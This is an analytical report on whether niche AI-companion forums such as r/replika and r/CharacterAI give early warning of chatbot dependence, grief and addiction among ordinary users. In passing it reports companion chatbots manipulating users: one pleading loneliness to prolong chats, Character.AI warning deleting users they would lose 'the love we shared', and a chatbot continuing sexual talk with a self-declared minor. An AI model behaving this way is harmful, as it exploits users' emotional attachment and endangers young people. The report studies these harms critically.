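# Niche AI user communities as early indicators of dependence harms

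## What it would take for a small community to give early warning

A niche AI user community is a small, self-selected and highly active group that gathers around one kind of AI use, usually in a public forum. Many of these groups meet on Reddit. Users of Replika, an app that acts as a friend or partner, write on r/replika. Users of Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, write on r/CharacterAI, and people who want to cut down on chatbots write on r/ChatbotAddiction. Some members describe grief after a company changed their chatbot, or being unable to stop using one. Others describe pressure to stay in a conversation, or new beliefs.

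These accounts would be a leading indicator if they appeared before ordinary users had the same problems and helped to predict them. Ordinary users are the general population of AI users, as measured by representative surveys or a large platform's records. The lead time is the gap between a pattern's first documented appearance in a niche community and its first among ordinary users.

A "small" community can have millions of users, though only a minority of them write posts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gave r/CharacterAI about 2.5 million users but only about 33 posts an hour normally, or 800 a day. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) studied 2,428 posts written over about three years on r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers, which had just over 26,500 members between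 them.

Researchers read forum posts mostly because harms show up there quickly. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues gathered 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026 and used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that described harm from AI. The team argues that experts take months or years to revise their lists of AI risks, and that a company's own logs miss whatever happens outside its product. People posted about their grief within days of a chatbot being withdrawn or altered. Complaints about AI systems taking actions their users had not approved rose steeply in early 2026, as companies released products that could act on a user's computer.

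Governments have a different problem, because they are legislating before the science has settled. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 American states that year, and 16 states had new laws by the end of July. The commission found little evidence that chatbot design causes emotional harm at the population level. It still recommended legislation because it judged that the harms already on record were serious and that waiting had gone badly with social media. Lawmakers in that position could use early evidence that is cheap to collect, provided it is reliable.

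### The products and their size

A companion app is a product built to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika is the best known, with about 2 million monthly users, according to a rough estimate by Sacra, a research firm that writes for investors. Appetizer Mobile, citing the analytics firm Appfigures, reports that companion apps, including Character.AI, had been downloaded 220 million times worldwide by July 2025, and that downloads in the first half of that year were up 88 percent from a year earlier. Those downloads may include people who tried an app only once.

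Roleplay platforms let people talk with fictional or user-made characters. Character.AI, one such platform, had roughly 20 million monthly users, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. In late 2025 the company limited and then ended conversations for users under 18.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have far more users. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users (IT之家, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). People mostly come to these products for other things, but many also use them for emotional purposes. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited by JCOTS, about half of American adults used chatbots and 14 percent used them for companionship or emotional support. AISI surveyed 2,028 people in Britain and found that a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. Of the whole sample, 8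 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily.

<br>

Those daily users may not have a companion app at all. In *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) scanned 110 platforms using web-traffic data from early 2025. They estimated that between 3.4 and 39.8 percent of general chatbot use was "parasocial", meaning it involved a one-sided relationship with the AI. The range is wide because the low figure counts companionship, roleplay and emotional conversation, while the high figure also counts small talk. Even by the low estimate, general chatbots drew about a third of all companion-type visits.

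An interview in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) shows how practical use and companionship can overlap. Vera, a 44-year-old in Massachusetts, was not looking for a companion when she began using AI in 2023 for tasks like working out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude had exchanged declarations of love.

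Agents, the newest of the four, are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, had fewer than a million weekly users in February 2026 and 5 million in early June, according to 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Codex and ChatGPT Work, a new agent for office tasks, together had 8 million by mid-July and, according to IT之家, more than 35 million by the end of September. Some of that jump came from OpenAI merging Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app. Still, when a niche grows this fast, there is very little time for a warning from it to be useful.

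### Dependence, persuasion and value drift

Dependence means AI use that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces relationships, duties or the ability to manage without the AI. It is not a clinical diagnosis. Someone fits this definition if they open a roleplay app for ten minutes before bed and are still typing at 2 a.m., keep missing their morning shift, and have deleted the app three times. Running an agent all day because a programming job requires it isn't enough by itself to count as dependence.

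An AI persuades a user when what it says, including pressure to keep talking, changes what the user believes or does. For example, a user types goodnight, the companion replies that it will be lonely, and the user stays another half hour. If the user logs off anyway, the companion has applied pressure without persuading them.

Value drift is a lasting change in a user's beliefs or values that develops over long AI use. For example, a man might take every quarrel with his sister to a chatbot for a year, come to believe that people owe their relatives nothing, and still believe it long after he stops consulting the chatbot. An opinion that fades within a week would not count. Changes in the model's character are called persona drift.

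Any of these can occur without leaving a person worse off. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm as being worse off overall than one would have been without the AI companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A forum post seldom establishes this, because its author knows how the past year went but can only guess how it would have gone otherwise.

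### Timing, prediction and transfer

A small community must meet three conditions to be a leading indicator. A pattern of dependence must appear there before it appears among ordinary users, a rise in the community must predict a later rise among ordinary users, and the same cause must be at work in both groups.

A community can report a problem before other users do without its complaints predicting how common the problem will become among them. Suppose a roleplay app gives its free users a new allowance of messages every midnight. In March, members of its forum begin to complain of lost sleep, in 40 posts that month. Six months later, in September, a survey asks ordinary chatbot users about sleep, and 3 percent say that late conversations keep them up. Over the winter, the forum complaints triple to 120 a month while the survey figure stays at 3 percent. Then the company moves the reset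 to noon. Complaints drop to ten a month, and the survey figure climbs to 5 percent. Anyone using the forum to forecast the survey would have predicted a rise and then a fall, and been wrong both times. The two groups also lost sleep for different reasons. Forum members were waiting up for their allowance, while the ordinary users were mostly students finishing coursework with a chatbot.

Even on timing, the community in this story doesn't clearly pass, because nobody had asked ordinary users about sleep before September. Forums leave public, dated records, whereas surveys start only when someone pays for them. An earlier record of a problem may only reflect where people looked first.

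A forum's early warning can mean a lead over institutions or a lead over ordinary users, and the two can be confused. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that describes online communities as "early-warning sensors", which record trouble well before developers or regulators acknowledge it. Rowe and colleagues likewise compare the speed of these communities with that of incident databases and expert reviews. Both describe a lead over institutions. When a company withdraws a model, forum members lose it on the same day as everyone else, so they may have no lead over ordinary users.

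Prediction needs repeated measurements of both forum members and ordinary users. The forum data has to improve on a forecast based on ordinary users' own past figures. This is hard to show when everything is growing, because two rising series will correlate whether or not either helps to predict the other. Posts about AI harm rose throughout the 18 months that Rowe and colleagues covered, and so did AI use. The team therefore tracked each harm's share of the posts as well as the raw count, which helps, but they left open whether users' worries reliably precede real harm.

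The case for expecting harms in niche products to appear in general ones rests mainly on their shared design. JCOTS argues that the risks come from the underlying language models and from features such as excessive agreement and the prolonging of conversations, however a product is labelled. If that is right, what happens on Replika could well happen on ChatGPT. Knox and colleagues suggest how causes such as training a system to maximise engagement could lead to harmful traits, and what effects those traits could have, but they offer these links as hypotheses for others to test. Without a shared cause, the problems reported on a forum might match those of ordinary users for a year or two by chance, then stop matching when one company changed its product.

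### Detecting a harm and forecasting its spread

A handful of detailed, credible accounts is enough to establish that a kind of harm exists and deserves a proper study. But forecasting how common the harm will become requires a rate, which can't be calculated without knowing how many people used the product, including those who had no trouble and wrote nothing.

Forum data rarely contain the denominator needed to calculate what share of users were harmed. In Rowe and colleagues' collection, about 8,500 posts, or 1.5 percent, concerned grief over a lost or altered companion. But the collection consists of posts about AI harm from forums that the team chose because such posts were common there, so the figure doesn't measure the share of users who grieved. When two researchers checked a sample of the posts that the language model had kept, about three in ten did not describe an AI harm. That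 error rate is acceptable for a search meant to miss as little as possible, but it would make a percentage based on those posts unreliable.

It is hard to infer how common a harm is on a large platform from the size of a small forum. Even if all 26,500 members of the two forums Zhu and colleagues studied were ChatGPT users in distress, they would make up only about one in 45,000 of its weekly users. But the forums could be the same size if the harm reached one user in a hundred and nearly all of those affected never posted about it.

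### Why a lead is plausible, and why it may mislead

Niche users often run into problems with AI dependence before the wider public does. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post from r/replika, dated to about 2022, whose author knew the companion was a program but still worried about what would happen to it if they stopped talking to it. ChatGPT launched only in November of that year, as CTV News notes. Attachment and guilt of this kind were on public record before most people had tried a chatbot.

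They also spend more time. Qian and colleagues found that visitors to mixed-use companion platforms, a group that includes Character.AI, returned 16 times a month for about six minutes a visit, or roughly an hour and a half in total. For companion-type use of general chatbots, they estimated nine visits a month of under two minutes each, or about a quarter of an hour. However, the mixed-use group also includes Snapchat, which people open for other reasons. If harm builds up with hours of use, it should appear sooner among these users.

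Safeguards were also weaker. Qian and colleagues examined the policies of 16 popular companion platforms and found that 15 had weak age checks. Heavy use and weak safeguards are reasons to expect harms to appear early in these communities, but they are also reasons to doubt that the same harms will appear elsewhere. A harm that depends on missing safeguards may never reach people whose chatbots have them, and people who spend five minutes a day with a chatbot may never develop a harm that takes five hours a day.

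The main doubt is that unusual people choose unusual uses, so their troubles may come more from who they are than from what the product did. This is selection bias, which arises when the people observed differ from the population in ways linked to the outcome. If lonely people sought out companion apps first, for instance, later users will be less lonely on average, and a forum of early adopters will overstate the harm to come. In Qian and colleagues' data, men accounted for 63 to 77 percent of use, depending on the type of product, and people aged 18 to 24 made up nearly 39 percent of users of the mixed-use and romantic platforms. Reddit's users also skew young, male, American and highly educated, so relying on Reddit posts filters the sample a second time, after the choice of product. Zhu and colleagues had no demographic information about their posters.

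## Grief over changed companions, from Replika in 2023 to ChatGPT in 2026

Comparing two different groups of users who had a similar experience can help show how far selection bias distorts a forum's warning. In February 2023, the company behind Replika changed how its companions behaved almost overnight. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 15 months. Some users of each product wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner.

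### Replika in February and March 2023

On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order against Luka, the American company that runs Replika. Press reports had described tests in which the app gave replies unsuitable for children. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people who said they were underage. The authority was also concerned about emotionally fragile adults, because Luka presented the app as a way to improve users' mood. It told Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy and asked for a report within 20 days. The order applied only to users in Italy and did not require Luka to remove erotic roleplay.

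Luka removed sexual roleplay worldwide, a feature that had been part of a subscription costing about $70 a year. Companions that used to join in now gave replies such as "let's change the subject", and Vice reported that some no longer seemed to know who their users were. In *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, Tong (2023) reported that Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, denied any connection to the Italian order, although the timing makes it an obvious explanation. Kuyda said she wanted to set safety and ethical standards.

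One Reddit user wrote that it was "like losing a best friend", and another described crying after a last loving conversation. Moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had "married" his companion, Lily Rose, inside the app, with his wife's permission. He told Tong that Lily Rose was "a shell of her former self" and that he didn't know how to tell the people around him he was grieving. On a forum he met a woman in California who was also mourning her chatbot, and they began texting to help each other cope.

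Luka made things worse by not explaining in the first weeks what it had done. Some of the roleplay came back and then went away again. The Replika that Vice tested mostly deflected sexual requests on a Tuesday and was more willing the next day. Users couldn't tell whether the companion they knew was gone for good.

Other users had disliked the old behaviour. In January, Vice reported complaints about companions that made uninvited sexual advances, including one that tried to act out a rape after the user told it to stop. These users had reason to welcome the February change, but much less reason to post about it on a forum.

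On 24 March, seven weeks after the removal, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February switch back to the earlier version. Kuyda acknowledged a common thread in users' stories, that their Replika's "personality was gone", according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. Boles (2026) notes in *Chatbot attachment issues* that Italy fined Luka 5 million euros in 2025.

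### How the forums changed

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues measured the reaction using 12,793 posts from January and February 2023, from every subreddit with "replika" in its name. They used language models to label each post's tone and main emotion, then compared posts from before 3 February with those from that day on. Posting rose from 93 a day to 374, and negative posts from 23 to 141. The negative share stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month.

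To check whether the February surge in negative posts reflected the time of year or a general dislike of updates, the team also looked at the same weeks in 2022 and at a different Replika update in June 2023. The share of negative posts fell slightly in both cases, so neither explanation seems likely.

Explicit signs of mental distress were much rarer than negative posts. Posts that matched a dictionary of mental health phrases, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of the total. Two of the researchers also checked 100 posts that the software had marked as sad and found that 65 were openly sad, 60 tied the sadness to changes in the Replika, and 40 described losing it altogether. The team compared posts rather than following individuals, so the extra posts could have come from newcomers or from regulars who wrote more.

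Companion forums aren't usually full of grief. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used three language models to sort 5,504 posts from eight such communities, including r/Replika and r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Only 45 percent concerned the writer's own bot, even though the search terms favoured posts about attachment. Of those, 33 percent were positive, 18 percent were negative, and a third contained no emotional language. A sudden increase in grieving posts therefore stands out, but the total number of posts on a companion forum is a poor measure of how many people are attached to a companion.

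### GPT-4o from August 2025 to February 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had publicised the new model in advance and had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, but some users experienced this change as coldness. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts that one student told OpenAI's chief executive the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

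OpenAI reversed its decision far faster than Luka had. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that it did so within 24 hours, while Lai says it took days. Paying users got the old model back, but with conditions. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for comfort might therefore lose it partway through an emotional conversation.

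OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that it had worked on the personality of newer models and added controls for warmth, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Developers could still use the model through the API, but that was little help to people who had only used it in the app.

OpenAI published no head count. If the 0.1 percent was a share of weekly users, who numbered 1.2 billion by the following September, at most about 1.2 million people were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. The figure also doesn't show how many people minded losing the model the first time. By January, GPT-5 and its successors had been the default for almost six months, and the figure left out anyone who had stopped using GPT-4o in the meantime.

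Users campaigned on X to keep the model, using the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, or about ten per account. Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February, even though OpenAI had given two weeks' notice this time. The campaigners had been organising for six months by then, so the higher peak may reflect their experience as much as deeper grief.

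Wu then used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, to classify people's reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. About 40 percent of the readable posts gave a reason, and a post could be assigned up to two. Of those posts, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent the model's style and the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent.

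In Lai's closer analysis of the first nine days, two researchers read all 1,482 English posts in the sample, which came from only 381 accounts. They found attachment in about 27 percent of the posts and reliance on the model for work in about 13 percent. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." But almost six in ten posts fitted none of the study's categories, which covered both work and companionship.

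These percentages vary considerably with the sample and the definition. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of posts written just after the switch to GPT-5, found that 78 percent of the Japanese posts expressed attachment to the model, compared with 38 percent of the English ones. A forecaster who read only the English posts would have badly underestimated the Japanese reaction. None of the three studies gives the share of ChatGPT's users who grieved.

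### Comparing the two reactions

De Freitas and his co-authors later added ChatGPT to their analysis and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 as *Mourning the loss of AI companions*. According to Boles's report on the paper for Harvard, they analysed 54,861 posts made to Replika and ChatGPT subreddits in the 30 days before and after each change.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
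| Change | End of erotic roleplay, 3 February 2023 | Withdrawal of GPT-4o, 7 August 2025 |
| Return of the old version | After seven weeks, for people who had joined before February | Within days, for paying users |
| Negative posts, before and after | 13% and 38% | 20% and 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |
| Size of the group with most to lose | 250,000 subscribers among 2 million users | 0.1% of users, by daily choice in January 2026 |

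The Replika forums reacted more strongly, though how much more is less clear. The published figures show the negative share rising by 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT. But the daily averages in the team's earlier paper imply that Replika's negative share rose from about 25 percent to 38, also a rise of 13 points. The two analyses used different sets of posts, and the gap between the products depends heavily on which starting level is right. Expressions of loss also rose more among Replika users in the published study, which is consistent with its headline figures.

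Users of both Replika and ChatGPT described the chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that people who wrote about either chatbot as someone they were attached to showed signs of poor mental health more often than other posters, and more often wanted the old version back. Among posts about this kind of loss, people mentioned mental health at fairly similar rates for the two products. People who saw the change as losing someone seem to have reacted in much the same way on both, though more of Replika's users seem to have seen it that way.

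De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people from Replika forums and found that they felt closer to their companion than to a close friend. Only family members ranked higher. De Freitas also reports that ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship they were asked about.

The Replika and OpenAI figures for the share of users affected measure different things. One in eight Replika users paid for the subscription that included erotic roleplay, although not all subscribers used it and some free users said their companions had changed too. OpenAI's figure, one in a thousand, is the share of users still choosing an old model months after the company had replaced it.

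The first withdrawal of GPT-4o came 916 days, or about 30 months, after the Replika change. That lead time is a poor measure of how fast attachment spreads from companion apps to general chatbots, because Luka and OpenAI chose both dates. In February 2023 ChatGPT was a little over two months old, and GPT-4o would not exist for another 15 months. However attached people then became to GPT-4o, they could not publicly mourn its loss until OpenAI withdrew it. Had OpenAI done so in the autumn of 2024, the lead time would have been about 20 months.

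The people who mourned GPT-4o were also a self-selected group among the users of a general-purpose product. De Freitas told Boles that he expected Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person, and that he suspected both their personal circumstances and the apps' design played a part. Rowe and colleagues' weekly counts, which peak at the ChatGPT events, also come from Reddit.

Both companies presented their changes as at least partly protective, and more such changes are likely. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) expect companions to end more often as regulators require safeguards for vulnerable users, and they found no platform that had deliberately designed for such endings. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions on several platforms. Language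 about anxiety, stress, suicide and grief rose on Reddit immediately after these disruptions, and several of these reactions were worse where users got little help with the transition. Anyone who plans to change a companion can therefore expect distress on its forum, but can't infer from it how many other users will be distressed.

### Mourning and disappointment

These people may simply have been customers who were angry that a company had worsened a product they paid for. A fair amount of evidence supports this reading. After the Replika change, 321 posts mentioned refunds, about five times as many as contained mental health phrases. Many GPT-4o users said its replacement was less creative or less useful at work, and one conceded that it might be smarter but found it unpleasant.

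De Freitas and colleagues tried to separate mourning from disappointment in a survey of 120 Replika users. Each person imagined that seven things no longer existed: their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. For each one, they rated how disappointed they would be, then how much they would mourn it and feel that life had less meaning. The disappointment question came first so that people would be less tempted to express disappointment through their later answers.

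On a scale of 0 to 100, people expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favourite app (75.4) as by losing their Replika (74.9), and about as disappointed by losing their car. But they expected to mourn the Replika more than the app, the car or the other objects. Its mourning score was 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a brand. This suggests that people didn't treat mourning as just another word for disappointment.

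The survey has weaknesses. People are not very good at predicting grief, and some respondents seem to have used the word "mourning" loosely, since mourning a brand scored 47. The team recruited through Replika's official subreddit and Discord channel, with help from the company's chief executive, and about half of the respondents regarded their Replika as a partner. How often people used something also explained more of the variation in mourning than what kind of thing it was.

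The team's experiments also included people other than Replika's most devoted users. In one, 320 users of companion apps, most without a subscription, imagined an update to their companion. Those who imagined it turning cold scored 51 for mourning, against 8 for those who imagined it staying the same. When the company in the scenario let users go back to the old version, the score after a cold update was 39. Restoring a companion, as both Luka and OpenAI did, may therefore reduce users' grief but not eliminate it.

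A second experiment, with 302 users, tested more directly whether people mourn because the product has become worse. It asked them to imagine an update that improved their companion. Better language skills raised mourning only a little, from 14 to 21. When the update also let the companion love 600 other people at once, mourning reached 40, even though participants agreed that the new version was technically more capable. That version does seem a worse product for anyone who wanted an exclusive relationship, but only because these customers had paid for a relationship, which a refund would not replace.

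*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, cites a survey of Replika users taken soon after the 2023 change. Users who felt that their companion was no longer the same individual reported more mourning and worse wellbeing.

The evidence that ChatGPT users felt grief comes mostly from their posts. Lai found that 28 percent of posts complaining about a loss of choice also demanded rights, compared with 15 percent of other posts, but they were not clearly more likely to use the language of grief. Anger at OpenAI's conduct and sorrow over the model therefore seem to have been partly separate, which is hard to explain if the sorrow was only a dramatic way of making a consumer complaint. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) goes further and, citing earlier research on companion apps, suggests reading the campaign as grief driven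 by attachment. That seems too sweeping for the campaign as a whole, given how many posts were about work, rights and the quality of answers.

Grief does not show that a person was dependent. Someone can mourn a chatbot they used for 20 minutes a day and that never interfered with their work or friendships. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of research on changed and lost AI companions, concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on them as a clinical disorder.

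Replika's users grieved 30 months before ChatGPT's, but the timing supports treating them as an early indicator only if a few thousand campaigners represent ordinary ChatGPT users. The evidence for a shared cause is stronger, since both companies removed a personality that people knew, and the experiments produced mourning by describing the same kind of loss. The case fails on prediction because the Replika posts of 2023 were a good guide to what some ChatGPT users would write in 2025, but not to how many would feel that way.

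## Withdrawal and attempts to quit among Character.AI users

Character.AI users have described distress when the service was only temporarily down, whereas the people who mourned Replika and GPT-4o had lost a particular chatbot, some of them permanently. During an outage on 10 June 2025, posting on r/CharacterAI rose to more than 30 times its usual rate, or roughly 1,000 posts an hour. AISI studied the forum over several days and found that large numbers of posts during outages described withdrawal symptoms, such as anxiety, depression and restlessness. Users also wrote about losing sleep and neglecting their responsibilities, and some asked other members for support.

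Outages have an advantage over quit attempts as evidence because users don't choose them. People who try to quit a chatbot are usually already worried about their use. An outage also interrupts people who have never considered stopping, so it can provoke a reaction that surprises them.

AISI's analysis can't show how common that reaction was. It gives no count of the posts that described symptoms, and the surge must include many people who only wanted to know whether the site was down for everyone. Even if all 1,000 posts in an hour came from different people, the posters would be only one in 2,500 of the forum's members. The others may have felt nothing, been asleep, or been too upset to write.

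AISI also does not compare the outage with one at, say, a popular online game. If restless players filled the game's forum just as quickly, the posts on r/CharacterAI would be stronger evidence of how people react to losing a favourite pastime than of anything specific to chatbots. The reports of lost sleep are also hard to interpret. Sleeping badly because the app is down is a different problem from sleeping badly because of using it until 3 a.m., and an outage could prompt people with either problem to post.

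### Six components of behavioural addiction

Researchers who look for addiction in such posts often rely on a model that the psychologist Mark Griffiths published in 2005. It has six components, and a student who roleplays with the same character every night could show all of them:

- Salience: the story dominates the student's thoughts, even in lessons.
- Mood modification: the student opens the app to calm down or cheer up.
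- Tolerance: half an hour used to be enough, and now the same effect takes three hours.
- Withdrawal: the student becomes anxious or irritable when the app is unavailable.
- Conflict: the habit damages friendships, schoolwork or other things the student cares about.
- Relapse: the student deletes the app, then reinstalls it and falls back into the old pattern.

Some of these signs are much weaker evidence of dependence than others. Many people use music or television to improve their mood, and people who fall in love also experience salience. Conflict and relapse come closest to dependence because they suggest that the use displaces something and is hard to reduce. The outage posts are mostly relevant to withdrawal.

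### Companion roles and signs of addiction

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) searched for all six of Griffiths' components in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, covering each community from its founding to October 2025. A language model first extracted 8,207 passages in which a person expressed a need and the companion responded. It then identified the companion's role in each passage, such as friend or coach, and which components the passage suggested.

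Friends accounted for 36 percent of the interactions and romantic partners for 31 percent. Mood modification was the most common sign across the roles, appearing in 38 percent of interactions with romantic partners. Salience was typical of romantic partners (29 percent) and of companions the team classed as soulmates (32 percent). Signs of conflict, such as harm to relationships or work, were more common with coaches (25 percent), guardians (19 percent) and friends (17 percent). Guardians are companions that steer users away from harmful behaviour.

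Coach chatbots are linked to more disruption in users' lives than romantic ones, possibly because people consult a coach about a failing career or marriage. Their posts would then mention trouble at work or at home whatever the chatbot does. The study can't separate that trouble from any that the chatbot caused.

The labels are also somewhat loose. The team renamed tolerance "attachment to chatbot", although someone can be deeply attached to a companion without needing more and more of it. One user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ended up "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". The team counts this as two signs of addiction, mood modification and salience, but a new crush could cause the same reaction. When human annotators checked a sample of 40 interactions, the model's accuracy was 80 percent for signs of addiction and 93 percent for harms.

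Character.AI also makes up a smaller share of the study than the size of its forum would suggest. About 62 percent of the posts came from r/replika and 28 percent from r/CharacterAI. Because r/CharacterAI was so large, the team sampled only posts with a popularity score (upvotes minus downvotes) above 25. This threshold could have favored good jokes about being hooked over plain accounts of failed attempts to quit.

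### Attempts to quit

Accounts of quitting are easier to find on forums dedicated to it. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to assign one main theme to each post from r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers. It assigned 176 posts to addiction, dependency and displaced relationships; 153 to relapse, recovery and support; 72 to coping strategies; and 56 to harm to mental health. The team reports that these four themes, grouped as "self-regulation difficulties", made up 38.57 percent of all posts, more than any other group.

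One user had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot. Another quit because they were already mentally unwell and couldn't keep playing a "toxic relationship simulator". A third deleted their social media and AI apps and tried to rebuild their days around exercise and other people. Some users remained distressed after they stopped.

The 38.57 percent is a poor estimate of how common such struggles are, even on these two forums. The study's counts add up to 1,185 posts, fewer than half of the 2,428 the team collected. The figure also depends on the choice of forums, since people go to r/ChatbotAddiction to discuss addiction and to r/AIDangers to discuss topics such as human extinction. The addiction theme was broad and included posts that called a chatbot comforting or asked whether chatbots help in the long run. The team also couldn't tell whether chatbots had caused people's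 distress, relieved it or made an existing problem worse.

Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues did a smaller study of 334 posts and comments from 14 forums. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, many users wrote that a chatbot dominated their thoughts, and others wrote that they had tried and failed to quit. Shen's team describes three patterns: escape into roleplay, emotional attachment, and endless loops of questions and answers.

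UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that the team thinks design is partly to blame. Neuroscience News gives the example of Character.AI, which warned users deleting their accounts that they would "lose everything", including "the love we shared". Such warnings, as well as the user's habit, may therefore contribute to some failed attempts to quit.

### Teenagers' accounts

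More than half of Character.AI's monthly users are reportedly under 24, according to Singapore Management University. Reddit doesn't display its users' ages, so researchers studying teenagers there have to infer them.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for language about attachment and overuse. They then used GPT-4o mini to classify whether each remaining user was likely to be between 13 and 17, based mainly on a stated age and partly on mentions of parents, teachers or exams. The final collection contained 3,930 posts by 3,523 users.

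In a test on 1,000 posts, 95 percent of the model's "teen" labels were correct, and it found 74 percent of the posts by teenagers. But nobody verified the posters' ages, so a university student who complained about teachers and exams could have counted as a teenager. Teenagers who never mentioned their age or school were easy to miss.

The largest group of posts (1,730) described harm from relying on a companion, including guilt, trouble at school and loss of control. One user used the app almost every day and had given up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept choosing the chatbot over revising for upcoming exams. A third did well in several hard classes but didn't enjoy it, because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

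Several users' accounts of losing access match AISI's outage findings. One had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Another used an AI coding tool to build their own version of a platform because they couldn't bear to wait for it to come back.

These posts show that some young people describe serious problems, but they cannot be used to estimate how many have them. The team's search gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress, or overuse with recovery, so unhappy posts were almost certain to make up a large share of the collection. It also includes posts from people who were glad of their companions. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with anyone else, and another practised romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt.

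An earlier study from the same university, Drexel, found much the same problems. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* lists lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. The agreement makes the findings more credible, but it would be stronger evidence if a different team had found the same problems by asking teenagers who don't post about chatbots.

### The restrictions on users under 18

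Families have sued chatbot companies, including Character.AI, over the deaths of young users. Zhu and colleagues note that courts have had to consider whether a chatbot's output is protected speech or a regulated product.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. There is little evidence about the effects of such restrictions, and most of it comes from posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected about several apps. Some users supported limits on sexual content but thought a complete ban went too far, because teenagers also used the apps for comfort and creativity. One user wrote that, as a minor, they could no longer use an app that had helped them manage their mental health. Another, afraid of being hacked or identified, left a platform that asked them to verify their face.

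Milder safeguards had not always worked, though. One user told a chatbot that they were underage, and it kept using sexual language. This is an argument for a firm cut-off, but it doesn't show that one makes teenagers better off.

None of these posts measures whether teenagers slept more, felt worse for a while or moved to another app. The ban cut off 17-year-olds on a known date but didn't affect 19-year-olds, so researchers could have compared the two groups' sleep and mood before and after. Forum posts are a poor substitute because the classifier depends on teenagers revealing their age, and the ban gave them a reason to hide it. Some may also have taken their characters elsewhere. One user in the study had copied old conversations to another account to keep the same characters. Another could have recreated a companion on a different service but expected it to feel like someone else.

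### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Some psychologists doubt that any of this amounts to addiction. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots for *Addictive Behaviors Reports* and concluded that the studies establish neither true psychological attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. The team compared what each study had measured with strict definitions of both terms (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

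In classic attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. Liking a chatbot or using it often isn't enough to count as attachment. Problematic use means losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and harm. Turning to a chatbot for reassurance doesn't meet that definition by itself.

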